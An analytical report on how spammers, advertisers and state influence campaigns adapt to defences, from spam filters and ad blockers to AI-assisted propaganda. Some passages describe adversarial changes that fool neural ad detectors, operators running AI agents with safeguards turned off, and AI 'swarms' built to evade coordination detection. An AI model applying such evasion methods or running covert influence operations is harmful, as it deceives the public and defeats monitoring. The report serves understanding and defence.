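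In every version, fewer messages reach inboxes. With the filter in place, spammers must send four million messages, at a cost of $40, to deliver one million. Each million delivered therefore has to earn $40, and if crowding holds earnings down, that can happen only when inboxes are less crowded than before. So even if the article's argument is correct, it gives no reason to expect more spam in people's inboxes. It does mean that networks would carry more spam and that mail companies would have to pay for handling it.

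The evidence on spam volume is ambiguous. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, put the spam sent to an average user without a filter at 36,000 messages in 2007 and 45,000 in 2008. This increase fits the article's prediction, but botnets had made sending much cheaper, which would also have increased the volume. Because a botnet's owner pays almost nothing to send another million messages, they have a reason to send as many as the machines can manage, whether or not people use filters.

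The article's second criticism is easier to accept. Spammers can find out for free which messages a filter has blocked, so every improvement in the filter also helps them correct their mistakes. The article proposes feeding them false information by creating many realistic fake email accounts that would receive spam and even reply to it. Fake addresses alone would have done little to hinder Storm, which could send to them almost for free, but fake customers would do more damage because a seller has to spend time or money to tell them from real ones.

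### Cutting off hosting and payments

Filters had not put the largest spammers out of business, so some defenders looked for services that many spammers shared. On 11 November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm, after a *Washington Post* investigation into its customers. McColo hosted the control servers for six major botnets. The infected computers kept running but no longer received orders, and Google saw spam fall by 70%. Spamhaus, an organisation that runs blocklists, observed that the machines began sending spam again when McColo briefly regained a connection.

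The drop did not last. By late January, Google's figure had risen 156% from its low point, which would put it at about 77% of its level before the shutdown. By the second half of March it had returned to that level, according to the technology news site eWeek. Google reported that spammers were investing in decentralised systems, which have no single host that a defender can disconnect.

People with good filters also gained less from the shutdown than the 70% suggests. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. The number of messages caught by its blocklist also fell by more than spam as a whole. The McColo botnets had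 been sending a lot of crude spam that simple checks could already stop.

A larger operation followed in March 2011 against Rustock, a botnet of over a million computers that could send 30 billion messages a day. Microsoft, the drug company Pfizer and others located its control servers and obtained court orders in the United States and the Netherlands to seize them. Global spam fell by a third at around the same time.

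Spammers can rent new servers, but *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Enright and colleagues, 2011) found that the services they use to take customers' money were much harder to replace. The researchers traced the business from email to delivery, buying goods to see who handled each step. A handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the pharmaceuticals, software and imitation luxury goods that the spam advertised.

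Researchers who continued this work tracked 40 sales programmes for about two years and attempted 676 purchases. Meanwhile, companies whose brands the sellers were using made their own purchases to identify the sellers' banks, then complained to the card network. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account went out of use within 30 days of the complaint. A test purchase cost tens of dollars, while a seller forced to change banks could lose more than $1 million that the old bank held in reserve.

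The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme. They compared accounts that disappeared after a complaint with accounts that disappeared without one.

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Went through a different bank | 46% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

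Complaints mostly drove sellers to other banks, and the share that seemed to stop selling hardly rose overall, but the results differed between two trades. For counterfeit software, 38% of accounts had no later successful purchase after a complaint, compared with 18% of accounts without one. For pharmaceuticals, the figures were 13% after a complaint and 18% without one. Only 16 software accounts had complaints, so the percentages are uncertain, but what the sellers wrote at the time supports them. One software programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for this kind of software.

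The researchers attribute the difference to persistence. A large software maker had pursued every programme and complained about each new account, so any bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble within weeks. A replacement account no longer lasted long enough to pay for itself. The complaints against pharmacies were less comprehensive, and the pharmacies were larger and more profitable.

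Even the software campaign did not stop all counterfeit sales. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products and selling counterfeits of other brands, which shifted the harm to other companies. Pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions and began using false codes to disguise their card payments as purchases of cosmetics or groceries. Close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code at the start of the study, but by the last two months about 70% carried a false one.

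Some sellers tried to keep out the undercover buyers, who acted much like the fake customers that *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* had proposed. Pharmacies telephoned new customers or asked for scans of their driving licence, credit card or prescription. Real customers objected. After one programme began to require photo identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Fake customers can therefore waste a seller's time and also provoke checks that drive away people who would have paid.

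### From bulk spam to targeted fraud

Kaspersky counted 44.99% of the world's email as spam in 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Where does the world's spam come from?* reports that Kaspersky's figure for 2015 was just over 55%, almost 12 points lower than the year before. The decline could mean that spammers were deterred or that people and companies sent more legitimate mail. There were about 1.22 spam messages for every legitimate one in 2015 and about 0.82 in 2025. If legitimate mail grew by half over that decade, spammers sent about as much spam in 2025 as in 2015.

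Filters have protected inboxes much better than they have deterred senders. By 2012, according to Conversable Economist, mail providers were stopping the vast majority of spam before it reached even the junk folder. Spammers kept sending anyway, and changed their methods whenever a filter began to block them. The clearest case of spammers giving up is the counterfeit software trade, where sellers quit after losing their banks, and filters played no direct part. Bulk advertisers who paid the market rate for sending may also have quit as delivery fell, but nobody seems to have counted them.

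Displacement is harder to prove, though recent figures point towards it. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from APWG, an industry association that collects reports of phishing, counted 1,069,681 phishing websites between April and June, 10.1% more than in the previous quarter. The June total of 425,808 was the highest for any month since April 2023. Phishing by text message rose 40% and phishing by telephone rose 20%. The share of phishing aimed at telecom companies fell from 33% in the first quarter to 4.2% in the second, while the share aimed at webmail and online software rose from 20% to 29.1%.

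Figures for a single quarter can't show that email filters pushed fraudsters to the telephone, and criminals may simply be following people to the channels they now use. But some methods are hard to explain except as ways to move victims out of protected channels. Kaspersky describes phishing emails that contain a QR code instead of a link. The code hides the address from the filter, and the victim scans it with a phone, which may have weaker security than an office computer. Other emails persuade people to move to a messaging app or call a number, which the email filter can't check.

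Fraudsters have also gone after larger sums. In business email compromise, someone poses as a company's executive or supplier and asks an employee for money. The average request for a bank transfer was $61,732 in the second quarter of 2026, over 600 times the value of a Storm pharmacy order. A fraudster who received the average amount from each success could spend $10 preparing each message and break even with one success in about 6,000 attempts. The number of requests rose 88% in a quarter, although APWG attributes much of the increase to one gang. Reported losses from business email compromise in the United States exceeded $3 billion in 2025, about 15 times what Rao and Reiley estimated all spammers earned worldwide.

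Filters probably encouraged this change, because they are best at recognising messages that many people receive. An email that a fraudster writes for one accountant has no near-copies in other inboxes and no earlier recipients to report it. But the amount of money at stake would have attracted criminals anyway, and the available figures can't separate the two causes. To the extent that filters did contribute, they better protected people from spam advertising cheap pills and left companies facing fewer but much costlier attempts at fraud.

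Language models reduce the work of tailoring messages, but criminals mostly use them for simpler tasks. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports on a study of malicious emails caught by Barracuda's filters. The researchers calibrated AI-text detectors on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. They estimated that by April 2025 AI had generated at least 51% of spam but only about 14% of business email compromise. Criminals used AI to correct their language and to produce versions of a message that they could test against each other. The messages appealed to urgency and pressure just as earlier ones had. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda detected, so it can't show how much AI helped other messages get through.

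Language models could change phishing most by personalising it, but most fraudsters do not seem to use them this way. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that models had written from people's public social media posts with real targeted phishing emails from APWG's collection. Between 75% and 92% of the model-written emails counted as personalised, depending on the model, against 8.6% of the real ones. The true figure for real emails may be higher, because people report only the messages they recognise as fraud, and well-personalised ones are harder to recognise. If the figure is that low, the most likely reason is that generic messages still earn enough, as the old method did for the fraudster who faced only a mild defence. In that case, a better filter against generic phishing could make personalisation worth the effort.

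## Ad blockers and the websites' response

A website can check whether its adverts have loaded and refuse to show its articles or videos to visitors who block them. Ad blocking therefore led websites to retaliate against people who used blockers, and it also led to a bargain between the makers of some blockers and advertisers. Spammers can't retaliate in this way against people who use filters, because they can't tell who those people are and have nothing to withhold from them.

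Advertising is mostly legal and often honest, and ad blockers don't try to single out misleading adverts. Their history shows how businesses that depend on persuasion react when they lose access to an audience. It shows less about how those businesses would react to people who still see the message but have learned to doubt it.

About 31.5% of internet users worldwide use an ad blocker, according to *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt. Estimates vary with the method. *Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?* (Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan, 2017) gives two estimates for US internet users in the mid-2010s: as many as 16%, based on downloads of the lists that blockers rely on, and 9%, based on a panel of people whose browsing a research company monitored.

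### From filter lists to access walls

When someone opens a news page, the browser sends separate requests for the text, the pictures and the adverts. The adverts usually come from an advertising company's servers. An ad blocker compares each request with a filter list and stops any that match. Other rules on the list hide parts of the page, such as a box named "banner_div", and exception rules let through anything the site needs to work.

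Volunteers maintain the most popular list, EasyList, using reports from users. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2020), in *Who Filters the Filters*, found that the list had grown from several hundred rules to over 60,000 in nine years. The volunteers rarely remove old rules, and 90% of the rules for blocking requests did not benefit users in ordinary browsing.

Websites responded with scripts that detect blockers, usually with bait. *The Ad Wars* (Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian, 2017) describes how the page requests a harmless file with a name like "advertising.js", or creates a box with a name that blockers look for. If the file fails to load or the box has no height, the visitor has a blocker. The site can then ask for a subscription or a donation, or put up an access wall that hides the content until the visitor switches the blocker off.

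The volunteers then wrote lists to defeat the detection scripts. Some rules stop the script from loading, others hide the notice, and others let the bait through so that the script detects no blocking. One of these lists, Anti-Adblock Killer, grew from 353 rules in 2014 to 1,811 in July 2016. It had rules for only 32% of the scripts within 100 days of their appearance on a site, compared with 82% for the EasyList project.

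Most websites used detection scripts from outside suppliers, including over 98% of those that Anti-Adblock Killer detected. The suppliers spread the cost of a new method over many customers, as the CAPTCHA-solving services did for spammers, but a single rule could defeat a script on every site that used it. Such general rules explain how EasyList could already block 42% of the scripts before the sites installed them.

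Researchers also found ways to hide the blocker. Zhu, Hu and colleagues, in *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis*, rewrote the detection code as it arrived so that it never detected a blocker. This worked on 352 of the 428 sites that had visibly reacted to a blocker, and broke only one site.

A website can avoid the lists by serving adverts from its own address, because a rule that blocks the address would block the site too. The blocker then has to recognise the adverts by their names in the page's code. Facebook, which serves its own adverts, changed those names in 2016. Blockers soon updated their rules, but Facebook could keep changing the names. A video service can also stitch the advert into the video on its own servers, so that both arrive as one stream. The blocker then has to work out where the advert begins and ends, since blocking the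 stream would also block the video.

### How many websites fought back

Counts of the websites that try to detect ad blockers vary widely. In *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking*, Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues (2016) collected over 200,000 scripts from the 5,000 most popular websites, grouped similar ones by computer and read the groups by hand. They found detection scripts on 335 sites, or 6.7%. The true figure could be higher, because they examined only scripts that more than five sites shared and could not recognise disguised code. At least one of three popular blockers could already stop the detection scripts from six of the 12 suppliers.

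Iqbal and colleagues looked for growth in anti-ad-blocking scripts by testing old copies of popular sites against the filter lists that existed at each date. The number of sites matched by the Anti-Adblock Killer list rose from zero in April 2014 to 331 in July 2016. But that list only began in 2014, so part of the rise comes from volunteers finding scripts that were already there. The EasyList rules matched only 16 sites in July 2016. *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (2019) reports 666 sites, or 13.3% of the top 5,000, using a newer list called Nano Defender, and also attributes the increase partly to a better list.

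Zhu and colleagues looked for detection scripts without using lists. They opened each site with and without a blocker and compared which branches of its code ran. On a test set, this method found 87% of the detection scripts and raised no false alarms. It found them on 30.5% of the 10,000 most popular sites.

Most of these sites did nothing that a visitor would notice. Zhu and colleagues checked 1,000 of them by hand and saw no visible reaction on 934. Many popular sites were quietly counting the visitors who used blockers. In terms of the profit formula, they carried on with less success while gathering the information they needed to decide whether a stronger response would be profitable. Mughees, Qian and Shafiq, in *Detecting Anti Ad-blockers in the Wild*, had looked only for visible reactions and found them on 686 of the top 100,000 sites.

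Access walls are risky for a website because visitors can go elsewhere. Shiller and colleagues observed that the German tabloid *Bild*'s traffic rank worsened substantially when it shut out people with blockers. Those visitors had brought in no advertising money, but some might have subscribed or shared its articles.

### Blockers that look at the page

Some adverts look like articles or ordinary posts. Regulators in the United States and elsewhere require that people can recognise them as adverts, so they usually carry a label such as "Sponsored". *The Future of Ad Blocking* (2017) proposed that blockers search for these labels, because advertisers could not remove them without breaking the rules.

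The blocker uBlock began looking for the word that labels ads on Facebook. Facebook responded by scrambling the label in the page's code while leaving it readable on the screen. It also planted false signs of advertising in ordinary posts, which made blockers hide those posts and spoiled the site for their users.

Tricks in a page's code don't fool a blocker that examines the finished page, as a person would. Adblock Plus trained a neural network called Sentinel to find adverts in screenshots of Facebook. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) tested seven image-recognising detectors, including two networks they had built to imitate Sentinel, on material from ten leading news sites. They made changes too small for people to notice, in some cases less than 1% of each pixel's range.

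These changes defeated every detector. Nearly all the attacks succeeded every time, including one in which the website laid a single 99% transparent pattern over the whole page. The least successful, a pattern that an advertising company could add to its adverts on the BBC's site, worked 95% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that a Facebook user could post an altered picture that made the blocker hide someone else's post.

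Tramèr and colleagues expect advertisers to have the advantage in this new arms race. A blocker runs on the visitor's computer, so an advertiser can download a copy and spend as long as necessary finding a pattern that fools it, while the blocker has to judge each page almost instantly. They showed in experiments that such attacks are possible, but did not find websites using them. Facebook could still get past blockers by scrambling its code, so it had little need for a more elaborate method.

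### What blocking cost the websites

Shiller and colleagues compared the share of visitors who used ad blockers at 2,574 sites with the sites' traffic ranks from June 2013 to April 2016. On average, 14.6% of a site's visitors used one. Each additional percentage point of blocking was associated with a traffic rank about 0.6% worse after 35 months. At that rate, a site where a fifth of visitors blocked adverts would lose about 12% of its traffic, and a fifth of the remaining visitors would bring in no advertising money. Its revenue would be about 70% (0.88 × 0.80) of what it would otherwise have been.

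The sites with the most blocking did not fall in rank in the second half of 2013, before blocking could have had much effect on what they published, which suggests they were not already in decline. The published version, *The effect of ad blocking on website traffic and quality* (Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan, 2018), also found that sites with more blocking cut the number of words they published. This supports the paper's explanation that sites with less money produced less for people to read.

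The largest fifth of the sites showed no clear loss of traffic. Shiller and colleagues suggest that big sites sell some adverts directly, promising the advertiser a fixed number of views at about five times the ordinary price. Blocking first reduces views of the cheap adverts that fill the remaining space, so it costs these sites little until it becomes very common.

Ranks are relative, so the study shows that sites with more blocking fell behind other sites, but it can't show that the web as a whole lost readers. One of its three researchers, Ryan, also worked for PageFair, which supplied the data on blocking and sold websites a way to get adverts past blockers. PageFair could check the paper for accuracy but had no control over its conclusions.

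Blocking may also make the web worse for people who do not block. The more people dislike adverts, the more likely they are to install a blocker, so the people who still see a site's adverts tend to be more tolerant of them. Shiller and colleagues draw on economic theory that predicts the site will then show these people more adverts. This may drive more people to install blockers, and in some versions of the theory the process continues until free content disappears.

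### The Acceptable Ads agreement

The advertising industry's trade body, the IAB, called ad blocking "robbery, plain and simple", but also admitted that advertisers had abused people's goodwill. Some advertisers were willing to negotiate, and Google and Microsoft both joined the Acceptable Ads programme. Under this programme, Adblock Plus and other blockers let through adverts that meet rules on matters such as size, placement and labelling. Small and medium-sized websites join for free, while large ones pay about 30% of the extra revenue they recover.

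A website can earn more by joining the agreement than by evading blockers. Suppose blocking costs a large website $200,000 a year, and showing acceptable adverts would recover $100,000. After paying $30,000 under the agreement, the site would keep $70,000. A technical trick that got every advert past the blockers would recover the full $200,000, but it would be more profitable only if it cost less than $130,000 a year, including updates each time the blockers adapted.

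Some scripts that detect ad blockers are now used to carry out the agreement on acceptable adverts. Zhu and colleagues found that the advertising company Criteo checked for a blocker and, if it found one, switched to acceptable adverts.

Both sides can also enforce the terms. A blocker can check whether an advert meets the rules on format and block it again if it does not, which gives advertisers a reason to comply. Spam filters cannot put comparable pressure on a spammer who can return under another name.

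Iqbal and colleagues report continuing concerns about the programme's criteria and about how openly it decides which adverts to allow. The fees also give a blocker's maker a financial interest in letting adverts through. The programme settled a dispute over annoying adverts, which are easier to police than deceptive ones. Its rules concern how an advert looks, so a small, clearly labelled advert can meet them and still mislead people.

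### When one side owns the browser

Google earns money from advertising and owns Chrome, the browser in which many people run their blockers. In November 2018 it announced Manifest V3, a new set of requirements for Chrome extensions. Previously, a blocker could inspect every request as it happened and decide whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, it has to give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Each extension can have up to 30,000 built-in rules, with some room for updates, and all the extensions in a browser share a limit of 330,000.

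Google said the change would protect people from malicious extensions, some of which had stolen data or inserted adverts of their own. Makers of blockers objected that fixed lists would make it harder to block new kinds of advert. Google then raised the limits, but still planned to phase out the old system by June 2025.

The new rules do not seem to have made blockers much worse. *Privacy vs. Profit* compared the old and new versions of four popular blockers on 114 websites, in ten rounds, and found no significant loss in their ability to block adverts or trackers. One blocker stopped more trackers than before. Blockers may have stayed effective partly because many of the filter rules on EasyList are useless, and a blocker can drop most of these without its users noticing.

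These tests measured how well blockers dealt with adverts that the blockers' developers already knew about. In an arms race, blockers must also respond quickly to new adverts, and Google now has more control over how quickly they can. It decides how many rules a blocker can have and what those rules can do, and it could tighten those limits.

Google also owns YouTube, where it can act against blockers directly. The Swedish site Adblock (2026) reported in November that, according to YouTube's help page, blocking adverts breaks YouTube's terms and people who continue may find that videos stop playing. Viewers can watch the adverts or pay for one of two subscriptions, the cheaper of which cost 99 kronor a month in Sweden. Many have chosen to pay, according to TechRadar's *YouTube Premium hits record 150 million subscribers*, but it is unclear from that total how many did so because YouTube had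 stopped their blocker.

People who neither pay to remove adverts nor block them may be seeing more of them. In *YouTube viewers report aggressive new ad surge. Are you affected?*, Siddiqui (2026) collected complaints about three adverts in a row instead of two and interruptions every three or four minutes. This fits the prediction that a site will show more adverts to the people who tolerate them. But the evidence is scattered complaints, and YouTube could have other reasons for showing more adverts, such as making its subscription more attractive.

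Google does not control every browser that people use to watch YouTube. In July 2026, the privacy company DuckDuckGo began blocking YouTube's adverts by default in its own browser, using filter lists from uBlock Origin (Gizchina, *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free*, 2026). Google's rules for Chrome extensions do not apply to DuckDuckGo's browser. YouTube can still change how it delivers videos, so the contest between YouTube and ad blockers continues, but only for people willing to switch browsers.

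### Why advertisers hold back

Advertisers and websites have used only some of the methods available to them, partly because of the law. Facebook hid its "Sponsored" label from ad blockers but kept it visible to people, as regulators require. Fraudsters don't label their messages, so a tool that looks for fraud lacks one of the best clues that ad blockers have. Nithyanand and colleagues point out that scripts that detect ad blockers may be illegal in the European Union because they examine a person's device without consent. Ad blockers have also faced legal challenges, but by 2016 they had won most of their cases in Germany.

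Websites also need their visitors to come back. Tramèr and colleagues assumed a website would not damage its own pages to beat a blocker, so they looked only for changes people could not see. A manipulator who does not mind a page looking odd can choose from many more changes. The 95% to 100% success rates may therefore understate how easily such a manipulator could fool this kind of detector.

Some manipulators resemble advertisers. A political party or the owner of an AI assistant has a name, a reputation and a legal address, so the makers of defence tools could negotiate with it and hold it to an agreement. The owner of an assistant could also block a tool that monitors the assistant's conversations, much as YouTube stops videos for people who use ad blockers. An investment fraudster has no such control over the victim's software, but would also have no reason to keep an agreement.

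## State and commercial influence campaigns after exposure and removal

An influence campaign is an organised attempt to sway an audience, often in another country, by people who hide who they are or whom they work for. Governments run some campaigns themselves and hire marketing firms to run others. The operators use false names, as fraudsters do, so defenders can't bargain with them as ad blocker makers did with advertisers. But a sponsor pays them, so unlike fraudsters, they can keep going even if they get nothing from the audience.

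### How investigators find a campaign and what happens next

Investigators look for signs that supposedly independent accounts or websites have the same operator. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group that specialises in online disinformation, describes one such search. The researchers collected over 1,650 posts on X from 45 campaigns against Armenia's government. They linked accounts that repeatedly appeared in the same campaigns, then scored how similar the posts' wording was from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical), giving more weight to rare words. They treated scores above 0.75 as a sign of coordination, though journalists covering the same event also use many of the same words. Six accounts had posted near-identical messages in eight or more campaigns.

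The strongest evidence linking websites is a shared email address, author account or tracking code. DFRLab found no shared tracking codes among the 12 sites it examined in one group, but nearly all of them used the same commercial page design. Three of the sites contained stray Russian words in otherwise fluent Armenian, as if a program had translated a Russian text and missed a few words.

Once investigators identify a campaign, platforms can close its accounts, AI companies can ban its operators, and governments can seize its web domains or impose sanctions. American prosecutors have used laws on money laundering, economic emergencies and foreign agents. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) criticises this case-by-case approach for leaving most of the infrastructure behind the campaigns in place.

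There are few public records of what operators do after their campaigns are exposed and removed. Companies usually publish a report when they remove a campaign, and another if they catch the same people again. When an operator doesn't appear in later reports, readers can't tell whether it gave up or learned to hide.

### Storm-1516 since its exposure

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian campaign that invents scandals, mostly about politicians Russia opposes. NewsGuard, a company that debunks false news, lists among the campaign's claims that France's president lost a testicle in a jet-ski accident and has a lower IQ than a gorilla. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, says the campaign began by August 2023. Linvill and Warren, two researchers at Clemson University, identified it later that year and described its methods in a December 2023 report, *Infektion's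 Evolution*. The operators publish an invented story, then use influencers to spread it until ordinary people repeat it without knowing where it came from.

| When | What defenders did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Linvill and Warren published their report | Carried on; VIGINUM counted 77 operations from August 2023 to early March 2025 |
| End of 2024 | The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise for directing and funding deepfakes about election candidates | Ran at least 45 campaigns against Armenia between June 2025 and June 2026 |
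| By early 2026 | VIGINUM issued a guide to help French local politicians spot such campaigns | Targeted Hungary's 2026 election and, by September, the Baltic states |

Seventy-seven operations in 19 months is about four a month, and Armenia alone later faced three or four a month. The two counts may define an operation differently, but comparing them gives no sign that exposure or sanctions reduced the volume. The new targets are poor evidence of displacement, because Hungary and Armenia both held elections in 2026 and Russia had reason to interfere there whatever France did.

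The operators did adopt some new methods. In late 2025, two lapsed Armenian web addresses that had belonged to a news company and a travel agency came back as news sites carrying false stories. DFRLab suggests the operators wanted old addresses because search engines rank them higher. A higher ranking would have been useful with or without any defence.

The operators also seem to pay for distribution. VIGINUM reported direct payments to social media accounts, and one pro-Trump X user claimed to be getting $100 a post. At that price, the 475 posts in 15 of the Armenian campaigns would have cost $47,500, or about 32 cents per thousand views, since they drew 149.5 million views. Nobody knows how many of the posts the operators paid for, and a view may mean only that someone scrolled past. About one view in 850 led to a like, a repost or some other interaction.

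A study of 11 stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, gives a better measure of what the campaign achieves. Each story contained a word that people had almost never used about him before, such as "yacht" or "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned both him and that word. In the week after a story appeared, these posts made up about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on average. Linvill argued in an interview (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*) that the operators want to change what people talk about more than what they believe, because politicians may mistake the talk for public opinion. A keyword count also includes posts that mock or deny the story, but these add to the talk too.

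Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance, the American vice president, repeated one of the network's stories.

Storm-1516 also seems to have taken over work from Russia's official media. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) reports that covert operations overtook state media in 2025 as the largest source of the false claims about the war that NewsGuard had debunked. State outlets under sanctions had reduced their activity, according to Odessa Journal's *Storm-1516*. If the sanctions caused that reduction, they deterred the outlets but not the government behind them, which switched to a method that was harder to sanction.

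### Doppelganger and Stop News

Doppelganger, another Russian campaign, copied the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* and filled the copies with anti-Ukraine articles. In 2024, the United States imposed sanctions on the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind the campaign, and seized 32 web domains. The company apparently kept operating. Asym Intel's weekly bulletin, *FIMI & Cognitive Warfare Monitor* (2026), lists the company's interference in Hungary's 2026 election as confirmed. Doppelganger may not have gained much of an audience, however. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* includes it among the AI-assisted campaigns that mass-produce poor content and get little response.

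Stop News is a smaller operation, but its return is better documented. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned its accounts and exposed it in October 2024. It appeared to be the work of a Russian marketing company, which posted propaganda for audiences in Africa and Britain on social media and fake news sites. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the same people were back on ChatGPT. They had kept their fake news sites but made far fewer AI images, previously the most noticeable part of their work. VIGINUM saw the same drop and dated it from when OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators had also begun using other companies' tools to make short videos with an AI-generated newsreader.

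The extra work attracted few followers. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. Its 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, and OpenAI saw no sign that the media had cited them.

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, from 1 to 6, by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. It lowered Stop News from 3 to 2 because later research cast doubt on the evidence for the original rating, not because the campaign had shrunk. The original rating had relied on apparent partnerships with British websites. The research suggested that these were fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to place their articles on the sites without the owners' knowledge.

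### Why removal may not deter

A contractor loses little when a platform closes its fake accounts. Suppose a sponsor pays a contractor $20,000 a month to run 1,000 fake accounts, which cost $1 each to replace. If the platform closes all of them every month, the contractor spends $1,000 on replacements, or 5% of its fee. It has no reason to quit until the sponsor stops paying, and the sponsor may know only what the contractor reports.

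OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) presents evidence of such reporting in a Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI named Dark Clark. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

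Some of the successes were real, however. In May 2026, the operators claimed to have sent schools in Peru a fake official email telling them to hold events that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles hold responsible for atrocities. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the campaign 5, the highest rating it has given an operation it disrupted.

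Operators can cite official denials and fact-checks in reports to their superiors as proof that somebody noticed the campaign. Some sponsors may want attention for its own sake. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because learning about a fake campaign can confuse people as much as the campaign itself would have. A public removal would then give the sponsor part of what it wanted. Defenders therefore have reason to be careful about how they publicise small campaigns, though nobody has shown how many sponsors think this way.

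### Small audiences and campaigns that ended

Most campaigns achieve little for their sponsors. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" that posed as Americans online around the 2016 election. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of its Twitter operation that found 1% of users saw 70% of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also aimed to spread distrust, an effect such a study could miss.

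Some campaigns do end. REST Media was an anonymous website that relied on Storm-1516's network for promotion. DFRLab linked it to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media operation, and in March 2026 the site announced that it was closing because of "sustained and coordinated pressure". Gnida Project's *Disinformation update* gives a different reason, that most of the site's articles had drawn fewer than a thousand views, so it may have closed for lack of readers. Its backers could still start another site under a new name.

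The Internet Research Agency closed in 2023, after its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a failed mutiny against Russia's military leaders. Defenders had spent years exposing it, removing its accounts and imposing sanctions without closing it. But its people and methods seem to have outlasted it. Meduza reports that Storm-1516, which was active by August 2023, is believed to include former employees of the agency. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI also found signs that Dark Clark was connected to a successor of Prigozhin's operations.

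### What AI has changed

AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, without clearly making each article more persuasive. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russia-linked website that published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it switched to AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that articles from before and after the switch were about equally persuasive in a survey of 880 American adults. Some articles still contained instructions to the AI, including one to keep "a cynical tone" about the American government. The study covered only one site, so other operators may have gained more or less from AI.

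*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) estimated that a language model would save propagandists money even if only about a quarter of its output was usable. Monitoring by AI companies could raise their costs, but not by much if propagandists can switch to open models, which they run on their own computers.

Schroeder and colleagues warn of a larger change, from AI that writes posts to "malicious swarms", groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, remember past conversations and work towards a shared goal while varying what they say. The agents could join a community, learn its slang, test which messages get a response and spread the successful ones. To readers, they would look like many independent people agreeing. Detection methods such as DFRLab's rely on accounts behaving too much alike, so a swarm could evade them by giving each account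 its own wording and habits. Schroeder and colleagues expect a lasting arms race and propose that defenders make campaigns costlier and more likely to be found out, since they can't prevent every one.

Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel released hundreds of agents that opened accounts on several platforms and posted false stories with little human help. The agents used open Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards turned off. The campaigns confirm that agents can run an operation from start to finish, but they were too crude to show that agents can win people's trust, as Schroeder and colleagues fear.

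The campaigns that have spread furthest rely on people. Dark Clark ran a sham research centre whose Latin American staff did genuine research and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The campaign used AI to help with fake leaked documents, audio scripts and internal reports. In the same month, OpenAI exposed an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven false names. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the campaign's AI-written social media comments, which few people read, only 2. It concluded that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier.

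OpenAI's ratings of influence campaigns have risen since May 2024, when none of the five described in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) scored above 2. But the 30 campaigns OpenAI has exposed are only those that used its models and got caught, and too few scored high to establish a trend. Among the 30, campaigns that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

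In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an October 2026 review of AI use in influence campaigns, DiResta concludes that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion. She describes Iranian propagandists using the chatbot Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor at Russia's state media using it to produce articles.

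### Did better defence cause the stronger methods?

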